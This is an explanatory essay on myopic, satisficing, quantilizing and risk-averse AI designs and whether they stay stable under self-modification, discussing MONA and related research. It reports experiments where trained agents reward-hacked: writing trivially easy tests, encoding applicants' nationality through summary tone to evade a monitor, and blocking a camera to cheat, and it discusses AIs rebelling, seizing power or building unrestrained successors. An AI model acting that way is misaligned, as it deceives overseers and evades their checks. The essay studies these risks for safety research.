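Only some kinds of short-sightedness conflict with time consistency. One agent might care equally about every step up to step 3 and not at all about later ones. Another might care only about the present step, and a third might care equally about the present step and the next one.

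| What the agent cares about | First self's weights on steps 2, 3 and 4 | Second self's weights on the same steps | Are they proportional? | Would the first self ever pay to change the second self's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step up to step 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | No |
| The present step only | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | No | No |
| The present step and the next | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Yes |

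Suppose the courier robot cares only about parcels it delivers by midnight on Friday. It ranks the remaining plans the same way on Thursday as it did on Monday. It may have a reason to avoid being switched off on Tuesday, but on Saturday it has no reason to do anything. Lattimore and Hutter call this "fixed lifetime" discounting and note that it is time-consistent. The drawback for a designer is that somebody has to choose the date in advance.

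*Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it cares only about the present step. It gives the example of an agent that scores points for imitating a person. This agent would never imitate badly now to make the next step easier, for instance by giving the person a simple plan that would be easy to imitate later.

This agent fails the proportionality test, because multiplying the first self's weight of 0 on step 2 by any number can't give the second self's weight of 1. But the two selves don't disagree about step 2, because the first has no preference about it and accepts whatever the second does. If making its later selves more far-sighted lowered its score at step 1 by a hundredth of a point, the first self would refuse, because it gives no weight to the later benefits. If the change didn't affect that score, it would be indifferent. So reflection gives it no motive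 to acquire long-term goals, but it also has no motive to stop somebody else from installing them if the installation doesn't lower its present score.

The third agent has a moving window: at each step, it cares only about that step and the next. Suppose it will have to choose at step 2 between 1 point immediately and 3 points at step 3. The first self cares about steps 1 and 2, so it values these options at 1 and 0. The second self cares about steps 2 and 3, so it values them at 1 and 3. The second self will wait for the 3 points if nothing stops it, and the first self would give up as much as 1 point to prevent this.

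These two selves are in conflict, and the first has a reason to change the second. But the change would make the second self ignore step 3, so it would look less far ahead than before. The agent would then earn at most 1 point instead of 3.

Reform can also work in the other direction. In the example with 10 and 12 points, the day-0 self would like to make the day-10 self wait, and people often bind themselves in this way. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. In both cases, the earlier self imposes its own weights on the later one. This makes the later self more far-sighted only if the earlier self already gave relatively more weight to the more distant date.

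### Putting things off for ever

The moving window can make an agent miss out on a lot of reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a prize once, and the prize grows the longer it waits. It's worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. An agent with a two-step window waits at step 1 because it sees that the prize will be worth 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it waits again because the prize will be worth 3/4 at step 3. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never takes the prize.

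The agent that cares only about the present step takes 1/2 immediately, so it does better than the agent that looks one step further. An agent that cares equally about every step up to step 3 takes 3/4 at step 3. An agent that multiplies each reward by 0.9 per step of delay also takes 3/4 at step 3, because the prize's discounted values at the first four steps are 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58.

The agent with the moving window could benefit from reflection, but it still wouldn't need longer-term goals. Strotz described two strategies for people who expect to abandon their plans. *Precommitment* means preventing the later self from abandoning the plan or penalizing it for doing so. *Consistent planning* means choosing the best plan that the later selves will actually follow. With precommitment, the first self would force the second to take the prize at step 2.

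Lattimore and Hutter analyse a form of consistent planning by treating the agent's selves at different steps as players in a game, each choosing one action. Suppose every self expects the selves at even-numbered steps to take the prize and those at odd-numbered steps to wait. The second self then has a reason to take the prize, worth 2/3 at that step, because if it waits, the third self will wait too, and the fourth will take the prize outside the second self's window. The first self is willing to wait for the 2/3. The agent therefore gets 2/3 even though none of its selves cares about anything more than one step ahead.

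In a second stable arrangement, the odd-numbered selves take the prize and the agent gets only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter think this ambiguity is another reason to give an agent time-consistent weights from the start. This advice is for designers, who could follow it by choosing a fixed date. Many game-playing programs use a moving window, looking a fixed number of moves ahead, and serious trouble of this kind seems rare. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that most strategic games don't reward endless postponement. They also prove that when the weights are nearly consistent, the agent's first self loses little from later changes of plan.

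### Who loses when a trader exploits the agent?

A trader can profit from an agent whose plans reverse. Suppose the agent with weights 1/(1 + t) holds a ticket for 10 points on day 10. On day 0, the trader offers to replace it with a ticket for 12 points on day 11, for a fee of 0.05 points. The agent values the new ticket at 0.09 points more than the old one, so it accepts. On day 10, the trader offers the old ticket back for a fee of 1 point. The agent accepts again because it values 10 points now, minus the fee, at 9 points and 12 points tomorrow at only 6. It ends up with its original ticket but has lost 1.05 points in fees.

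Both selves have reason to regret this. The whole series is worth about 0.77 by the day-0 self's weights, compared with 0.91 for refusing both trades, and by the day-10 self's weights it leaves 9 points instead of 10. But if the day-0 self foresees the second trade, it can avoid the loss by keeping the original ticket or finding a way to lock in the 12 points. It can do either without caring about any date it ignored before.

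The result is different for the agent that cares only about the present step. Suppose it earns 10 points a day from Monday to Friday. On each of the first four days, a trader offers it 1 point now for the next day's 10, and it always accepts. It gets 11 points on Monday, 1 on each of the next three days and none on Friday. Its total is 14 points, compared with 50 without the trades.

The agent has lost 36 points over the week, but Monday's self gained a point. Tuesday's self would rather have had its 10 points, but Monday's self had already sold them, so the best Tuesday's self can do is sell Wednesday's. No trader can leave every self of this agent worse off by its own standard, because the first self accepts only trades that benefit it at step 1, and nothing that happens later matters to it. The agent's owner may well want to stop the sales, but only because the owner cares about the whole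 week.

### Should an agent keep its old plans?

Whether this agent is irrational depends partly on whether rationality applies to a person at one moment or to a whole life. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that every requirement of rationality applies to an agent at a single time. On this view, your later self doesn't have to agree with your present self, just as another person doesn't. Two people can each choose sensibly and still get a result that both dislike, and so can your present and later selves.

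Strotz made a similar point in 1955, writing that it isn't rational to obey a plan that is no longer the best just because it once was. He also described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", so that asking what is best for one person over a lifetime raises the same problems as comparing different people's interests.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the opposing view, which he called *resolute choice*. A resolute agent carries out a plan it had good reason to adopt, even if it would choose something else when starting afresh. In the first example, it would wait for the 12 points because it had planned to. This is attractive because the agent can't lose its 1.05 points to the trader and doesn't need a lock. Defenders of time-slice rationality can reply that the day-10 self still has to give up something it prefers for a plan that, in effect, somebody else made.

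Neither view requires an agent to have long-term goals. If time-slice rationality is correct, an agent isn't required to agree with its earlier selves. If agents should keep their plans, that duty can only preserve goals the earlier self already had. The agent that cares only about the present step has no plan for the next step, and the agent with the moving window should take 1 point at step 2 and give up the 3 points.

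### Competition from agents that look further ahead

Short-sighted agents might still disappear because patient ones do better. Suppose two agents start with 100 coins each, and any coins they don't spend grow by 10% a step. One cares only about the present and spends everything immediately, while the other waits ten steps and has about 259 coins. If their owners compare them after ten steps and copy the richer one, the patient agent will spread. Developers who train AI systems on long tasks may select for patience in a similar way.

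Looking a little further ahead doesn't always help, as the growing prize example showed. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-step problem in which a one-step planner earns 91 points, the most possible, while a two-step planner gets −91. But an agent that plans perfectly to the end can't do worse than either. Competition therefore favours agents that plan at least as far ahead as whoever is judging them looks.

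A short-sighted agent could compete if somebody else did the looking ahead. Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, developed a training method that relies on this. Its name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its senior author is Rohin Shah, who made the objection to coherence arguments. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA leaves later rewards out of the sum. The agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

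$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where s is the current state, r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's approval. The approval expresses how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on.

In the choice between 1 point at step 2 and 3 points at step 3, an agent that cares only about the present would normally take the 1. If the overseer gives 3 points of approval for waiting, waiting scores 0 + 3 and taking the point scores 1 + 0, so the agent waits. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval always equals what an optimal agent could expect to earn from the next step onwards, the one-step agent behaves optimally over the whole task. Its behaviour may then look far-sighted, although the foresight comes entirely from the overseer.

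MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes an action that looks harmless and later uses it to earn a high score in a way its designers didn't want. A MONA agent provably has no incentive to influence any state or reward after the present step, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

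### What happened in the MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, giving both agents the same rewards in each comparison. The first two environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its code passed these tests but did badly on separate, better ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones. The researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer at the start, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

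In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed at about 70%, the best possible without using nationality.

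The third environment was a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. In a version with a neural network, the ordinary agent cheated this way in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what they wanted in 99.9%. Agents cheated more often when the researchers let them plan over more steps, but they needed to plan further ahead to do the task well when the approval was less accurate.

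These results show that a short horizon can be an advantage when the rewards are flawed. They are weaker evidence about competition in general, because the researchers chose environments where planning ahead would lead to cheating. A reader of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about the paper wanted to see tasks that hadn't been selected for this purpose. The researchers replied that they did too, but that when they began, they had found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models in more realistic settings.

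### The price of a short horizon

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't trying to maximise the total. It also can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended it for systems much more capable than people.

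This gives developers a reason to let approval depend on results. For example, the overseer could let a separate copy of the AI finish the task, then approve the first action if the result was good. When the researchers tried this with the loan applications, the agent again learned to cheat, writing summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision, even though it was still optimising only one step. In the extreme case, the overseer waits to see the real result and rewards each action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

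Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval that comes from a trained model instead of an exact calculation. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of cases. This may be weak evidence about short horizons, since the run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. Most configurations were also run only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so longer training might have produced either a more useful agent or one that cheats.

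Training an agent on one step at a time also doesn't guarantee that it will care only about one step. Farquhar and colleagues worry that a system might acquire goals that differ from its rewards, reason about how it works, and take a single action that commits its later selves to those goals. Their method, MONA, gives it no incentive to do this. But if the system already cared about later steps, it would have a motive to do so, unlike an agent that cares only about the present.

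## Whether satisficers and agents with bounded utility become maximisers

An agent that plans years ahead might still do little harm if it wanted only a modest amount of something. The woman with her bus fare plans her journey home but has no use for a fifth pound. Researchers have proposed several designs for an AI that would want only a limited amount. As with short-sighted agents, we need to ask whether such an AI would keep its limited wants once it could change itself.

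People use the word "satisficer" for two designs. Strictly, a *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. An agent with a *bounded utility function* looks for the best option, like any other maximiser, but its utility can't exceed a fixed limit.

Suppose a satisficer and a bounded agent each have a target of nine paperclips. The satisficer counts every paperclip as 1 and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least 9. The bounded agent counts the first nine paperclips as 1 each and any more as 0, then maximises the expected total. Both are offered a gamble with a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, and otherwise none. The expected number of paperclips is 10, so the satisficer accepts, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The gamble is worth only 9 × 10<sup>−100</sup> to the bounded agent, which would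 much rather make nine paperclips.

### Which design breaks the axioms?

Suppose a satisficer accepts any option with an expected value of at least 5 and has no preference among the options it accepts. It is then indifferent between an option worth 10 and one worth 6. Now suppose it gets the option it chooses only if a coin lands heads, and gets something worth 0 if the coin lands tails. The expected values are now 5 and 3, so only the first choice is acceptable. Mixing both options with the same third option has turned indifference into a preference, which violates the independence axiom.

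The same coin can also remove a preference. The satisficer accepts an option worth 6 and rejects one worth 4, but after the mixing they are worth 3 and 2, and it rejects both. (If it takes the best available option whenever nothing passes, it avoids this second problem but not the first.)

The bounded agent maximises the expected value of a function, so it satisfies all four axioms and has no incoherence to correct. It also has a reason to keep the limit, because removing it would lead to choices the agent now considers worse. Given a choice between nine paperclips for certain and a 50% chance of 20, an unbounded maximiser would take the gamble, which produces ten on average. The bounded agent values 20 paperclips the same as nine, so it values the gamble at 4.5 and the certain nine at 9.

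### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer that can improve itself has a very easy way to reach its threshold. It can turn itself into a maximiser. If U is the utility and E stands for an expected value, then in general

$$E[U \mid \text{an agent maximises } U]\ \ge\ E[U \mid \text{an otherwise equal agent satisfices } U].$$

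This holds because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes does not. Armstrong allowed an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers.

Instead of following any given strategy for reaching its threshold, a satisficer could turn itself into a maximiser, which would do at least as well. If the original strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier plan. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have found an extremely good way to ban such plans.

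The inequality gives a maximiser a reason to prefer maximisers. But as one of Armstrong's readers pointed out, a satisficer doesn't care about utility above its threshold. Suppose its threshold is 9, and it expects a utility of 9.5 if it stays as it is and 50 if it becomes a maximiser. Both options meet the threshold, so it has no reason to prefer either.

It has a reason to change only if staying as it is would leave it below the threshold. Another reader gave an example. A contestant on a game show has a threshold of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, ten. She knows that she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects

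$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 9 = 8.5,$$

which isn't enough. If she turned herself into a maximiser, she would refuse the nine and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself.

Her trouble comes from violating independence. After winning the toss, she finds nine and ten paperclips equally acceptable, but when each is mixed with the same 50% chance of eight, only the mixture with ten meets her threshold. She could fix this without becoming a maximiser by committing to refuse the nine. Armstrong's readers also noted that an agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance would pick "refuse the nine" and follow it. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. But when several strategies meet the threshold, the agent can still choose among them as a satisficer would. So the example gives her a reason to plan consistently, but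 not to maximise paperclips in every future choice.

### Why indifference is not safe

A satisficer that is merely indifferent to becoming a maximiser could still become one by accident. Suppose it picks at random from 1,000 acceptable plans each time it has to choose, and one of these plans is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. The chance is only 0.1% per choice, but over 1,000 choices it grows to

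$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

A satisficer that becomes a maximiser is likely to remain one, because a maximiser would expect less utility if it changed back. A satisficer that tried the simplest plans first might become a maximiser much sooner.

A satisficer might also build a maximiser as a tool. One of Armstrong's readers thought this was the real problem, since the tool could keep gathering resources after the satisficer had enough. So Armstrong's warning seems sound for many satisficers, even though most of them wouldn't want to become maximisers in any ordinary sense of "want".

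We might try to give the satisficer a reason to stay as it is by requiring that its expected utility never fall below the threshold in future. Armstrong tried something like this and couldn't get it to work. Once such an agent passed the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off. It would then receive no new information, so its expected utility could never fall.

### How certain does a bounded agent need to be?

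An agent with bounded utility doesn't chase tiny chances of enormous rewards, but it might work too hard to make sure of a small reward. Bostrom worried that an AI with the goal of making a fixed number of paperclips would never be completely certain it had succeeded, and so might use more and more resources to check.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if there are at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9% sure that there are. A careful recount would raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009 in expected utility. If recounting has a downside worth more than 0.0009 in utility, the agent won't do it.

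If each further recount also removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the gains are 0.0009, 0.00009, 0.000009 and so on. If each recount lowers the agent's utility by 0.0001, the agent counts once more and then stops. If recounting doesn't lower its utility, it never stops. It would then also turn a city into measuring equipment if that made the count slightly better.

The doubt remaining at the start is only 0.001, so no plan can be worth more than that to the agent. A small penalty for using resources and causing side effects is therefore enough to rule out very ambitious plans. But the penalty has to be in the agent's own utility function. If the agent takes electricity from a hospital, the patients are harmed, but the agent loses nothing unless its utility depends on the patients or someone might punish it.

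The risk of failure can give the agent a reason not to seize the city. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of provoking people into melting down the paperclips. The agent's chance of success would then be at most 99%, which is lower than the 99.9% it already has. One of Armstrong's readers similarly argued that a modest agent might avoid taking over the world because the attempt would arouse opposition. This risk protects people only while they can still defeat the agent.

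The shape of the utility function also matters. If utility stops rising at ten paperclips, the agent has no reason to make an eleventh except as insurance against a miscount. The function n/(n + 1), where n is the number of paperclips, is also bounded because it never reaches 1, but it always rises with n. Going from 9 paperclips to 99 raises it from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent with this utility function always gains a little from having more, so even if it can count perfectly, it will stop only if making more has a drawback that outweighs the gain.

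All these agents are coherent, whether or not their utility functions penalise side effects. An agent with such a penalty has a reason to keep it, just as the bicycle system had a reason to keep its dislike of lying. But if the penalty covers only the agent's own side effects, the agent might build a successor that ignores side effects.

### Satisficers and power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends Turner's theorems about optimal policies to agents that don't look for the best policy, such as satisficers. The paper simplifies the game Pac-Man to three possible endings, in which a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. The last two require the player to survive.

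Turner defines a satisficer as an agent that picks at random, with equal chances, from all the options that reach its threshold. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. We can assign these numbers to the endings in six ways, and count how many of them make the satisficer more likely to die or to survive:

| Threshold | More likely to die | Equally likely | More likely to survive |
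|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With a threshold of 10, the satisficer behaves exactly like a maximiser. Lowering the threshold doesn't reduce its average chance of survival across the six assignments, which is two thirds in every row.

Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if, whenever it favours a smaller set of outcomes, we can swap some of its settings, here the utilities, so that it favours a larger set instead. If there are always n such swaps, and they all lead to different settings, then at least n times as many settings make it favour the larger set as the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because we can swap the utility of dying with that of either fruit.

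The result applies only if the agent chooses between outcomes according to their utilities, the surviving side contains copies of the options on the other side, and the swapped utilities are allowed. It doesn't cover an agent that always chooses to die, because that agent isn't retargetable. It also doesn't cover an agent that presses buttons at random in the full game, since it would soon run into a ghost without reaching the later outcomes. Nor does it cover a satisficer that does nothing whenever doing nothing is acceptable. If doing nothing leads to death, that satisficer dies in four of the six assignments when the threshold is 5.

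Thorstad's objection to counting shuffled utility functions applies here too. The count also gives no reason to think that a satisficer would keep gathering resources beyond what its chosen plan needs. But it does show that we can't make an agent safe just by lowering its threshold.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful way to choose at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, illustrates the problem using an expected utility maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market. The maximiser chooses its actions without taking into account whether they might accidentally cause a crash.

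Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, needs a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often human traders would choose it. As *When to use quantilization* explains, a q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

For example, suppose human traders are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The plan that makes the most money also crashes the market, and the other 999 are harmless. A maximiser always chooses the plan that causes the crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so its chance of causing a crash is 1%, compared with 0.1% for a human trader.

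The same reasoning gives a limit on harm of any kind. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Picking from the top fraction q can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm that people would do on average. The main attraction of the design is that this limit holds even if we don't know what the harm is. A smaller q gives more utility but a weaker limit, and when q is 1 the quantilizer imitates people. According to *When to use quantilization*, this guarantee is the best available when the designers may have left harms but not benefits out of the utility function, and the missing harms aren't mistakes that people often make.

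A quantilizer isn't coherent. Suppose its base distribution makes eight plans, worth 1 to 8, equally likely, and q is one half. It then picks at random from the top half, the plans worth 5 to 8, so it may choose the 5 but never the 4. If the plans worth 7 and 8 become unavailable, the top half is 4, 5 and 6, and it is equally likely to choose the 4 or the 5. No fixed ranking of the plans fits both choices.

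A quantilizer also has no preference for remaining a quantilizer. If "become a maximiser" is one of its options, that option will rank near the top. The base distribution protects against this. If people would choose that option one time in a billion and q is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses it at most one time in ten million.

This limit can fail if the quantilizer treats each step of a long plan as a separate choice. Suppose seizing power takes five steps, each of which people take one time in ten, independently of the others. People take all five steps once in 100,000 times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks whole plans takes all five at most once in 10,000 times. But if it ranks the actions separately at each step, and the dangerous action always makes up the top tenth, it is certain to take all five.

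### Aiming at a target

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed *aspiration-based* agents, which try to bring the expected amount of something to a target instead of making it as large as possible. Suppose the target is 9 paperclips, and the agent can use a small machine that makes 6 or a large one that makes 12. It can choose between them by tossing a fair coin, which makes the expected number 9. In a longer task, after each step the agent works out what it could still achieve and adjusts its target for the remaining steps so that the overall expected amount stays the same.

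This agent breaks independence as well. It prefers a certain nine paperclips to either a certain six or a certain twelve. Independence then requires it to prefer the certain nine to a coin toss between six and twelve, but it treats the two as equally good. A similar agent with coherent preferences would lose utility for every paperclip above or below nine. It would dislike the coin toss and have a reason to keep checking that it had exactly nine. Heitzig's agent has no such reason, because being surer of the number doesn't bring the expected number any closer to the target.

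Unlike an ordinary satisficer, an agent that aims at a target has a reason not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the target. One of Armstrong's readers suggested a similar agent, which is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and noted that it would strictly prefer to stay as it was.

But the target doesn't rule out every dangerous plan. Suppose a maximiser would make 900 paperclips. An agent that switches it on with a probability of 1%, and otherwise does nothing, also expects to make nine. Heitzig and colleagues add further criteria, such as avoiding side effects, for choosing among the plans that meet the target. In this example, only those criteria could keep the agent moderate.

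### Making AIs averse to risk

A more recent proposal uses a bounded utility function and so keeps all four axioms. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest training AIs so that extra resources matter less and less to them. If w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, one such utility function is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}.$$

An AI with 394 dollars has a utility of about 0.98, and owning the universe would raise it only to 1.

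The aim is to make it cheap to pay an AI with bad goals not to rebel. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks that, if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance people will pay what they promised. An AI that wants as many resources as possible would need an offer of more than half the universe's resources. The risk-averse AI cooperates if 0.51 × u(payment) is more than 0.5, which takes about 394 dollars, or roughly ten cents a day.

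Bostrom's worry about certainty applies here in another form. Because this AI gains little from more money, small differences in probability matter a lot. If it is 99.9% sure that a rebellion would succeed and 99% sure of being paid, no payment is large enough to dissuade it, since even an unlimited one has an expected utility of only 0.99. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could then help people align stronger ones.

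The function also has no lower limit. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and that applies the same utility function to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse useful instructions, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare.

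Would such an AI reason its way out of being risk-averse? One argument for doing so is that bad luck tends to average out over many bets. Suppose the AI can toss a fair coin to win 120 dollars or lose 100. Under its utility function it should refuse any bet X for which the expected value of e<sup>−0.01X</sup> is above 1, and here

$$0.5\,e^{-1.2} + 0.5\,e^{1} \approx 1.51.$$

Many people who refused a single toss might accept a hundred, because they would win 1,000 dollars on average and have only about an 18% chance of ending behind. The AI would still refuse, because the figures for independent tosses multiply, and 1.51<sup>100</sup> is even further above 1. Some other kinds of risk-averse agent would accept the bets once they expected enough of them.

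Thornley and MacAskill conclude that these preferences seem stable under reflection, though they also consider the preferences unwise. Their conclusion about stability seems right as far as coherence is concerned. Like the agent that counts only nine paperclips, the AI has a reason to keep its utility function. But if the AI cares only about its own wealth, it has no similar reason to make its successors risk-averse.

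It may be harder to give an AI these preferences in the first place. Developers can train it on small bets but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to very high ones. It largely did, but even their best models chose the option representing rebellion about a third of the time when the imaginary stakes were astronomical.

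Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four open models to act as if risk aversion were part of their character. This made the models more risk-averse, even on kinds of questions left out of the training. All four also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and one was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, one reader worried that risk aversion might make an AI that was secretly working against its developers too cautious to make deals with them.

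Current models may be moving toward risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which is what their method gives for a perfectly risk-neutral agent. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are generally more consistent because these models more often calculate the expected number of tokens and choose the option with the larger one. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and remained more risk-averse, so the researchers don't think making models larger inevitably makes them risk-neutral. The axioms don't require risk neutrality either, since a model could satisfy all four and always treat that gamble as worth 7.57 tokens.

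## Whether training for task success supplies the missing assumption

Developers don't choose an AI's utility function at random. They train a system to write code that runs or to win games, and they keep the changes that make it succeed more often. This is probably the best way to repair the coherence argument. If training rewards results, the system may come to care about results, and an agent that cares about results does lose something when its choices lead it back to where it started.

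### Training the fruit trader

Yudkowsky replied in a 2026 comment under Shah's essay, starting from the example of a trader who pays three cents to get back its own apple. He argued that if an AI like this learns by reinforcement in almost any environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that run in circles will score lower, so training will remove them. Evolution does much the same, he said, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. Training would also remove any preference for histories that contain circular trades. Yudkowsky thought people who raised the objection about histories had lost track of what the argument was about.

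For example, suppose the courier robot's trainers give it 10 points for delivering a parcel and take off 1 point for each ride in the lift. A robot that rides up and delivers the parcel scores 9. A robot that rides up, down and up again before making the delivery scores 7. The second robot may be coherent if it likes riding in lifts, but training will still make it more like the first.

Another commenter replied that the argument needs both an explanation of why outcomes matter to the agent and the claim that, if they do, a very competent agent will seek things like power and survival. Shah's point was only that the explanation can't be left out. The commenter thought training on results was a perfectly good way to supply it, and he had a list of others. He strongly expected future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and he thought the gap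 might matter a lot to people trying to make AI safe.

A third commenter thought the title of Shah's essay was false. They argued that developers already train AIs to do something close to maximising reward, and that this is enough for the argument to work. The reply was that coherence arguments usually define "better" by the agent's own preferences. If we instead define a coherent agent as one that effectively brings about future outcomes, we can derive goal-directedness, but the derivation is partly circular.

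This answer seems right, and Yudkowsky's own example shows why. If lift rides carry no penalty and the robot has no deadline, both robots score 10, so training does not select against the extra rides. If rides do lower the score, training removes them whether or not the robot has anything we would call a preference. The grading therefore determines which circular rides disappear, and coherence helps us describe the resulting robot.

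### From getting results to wanting them

A longer version of the repair came up in 2021, when Yudkowsky debated Ngo about how hard it would be to make AI safe. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed that debate in November 2021, starting from a summary by Shah. According to the summary, an AI that has a large effect on the world needs plans that still work when something goes wrong. The simplest way to produce such plans is to forecast what might happen, look for obstacles and search for ways around them, which Shah calls "consequentialist" reasoning. Developers select systems that can do impressive things, so they will eventually select systems that reason this way, although the selection doesn't determine which goals the plans serve.

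This argument does not use money pumps. Yudkowsky asked people not to call it his main argument, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the theorems about taking resources from other regions, made a related argument in 2023. He says an AI "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioural sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He expects the ability to complete long tasks to go together with wanting things in this sense, because long tasks are full of surprises.

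We can see why the length of the task matters. Suppose something unexpected happens at every stage of a task. A robot that follows a fixed procedure copes 90% of the time, and a robot that looks for another way to get the result copes 99% of the time. On a task with one stage there isn't much between them. On a task with 50 stages, their chances of success are

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

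Training on long tasks therefore favours the second robot much more strongly. This is good evidence that developers will end up with systems that want results in Soares's sense, though largely because any system that succeeds despite many obstacles wants success by his definition. It doesn't follow that the system wants anything after the task is over, or that it would use every possible means to succeed.

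One commenter on Byrnes's work gave the steps of the argument in what seems the right order. We first assume that an advanced AI will be useful for certain tasks and general enough to handle a wide range of obstacles. This limits what its goals can be about. We use coherence arguments only after this step, along with a couple of other assumptions, to justify describing the AI with probabilities and utilities. The commenter admitted they had once read Yudkowsky's essays as proving more about AI risk than this.

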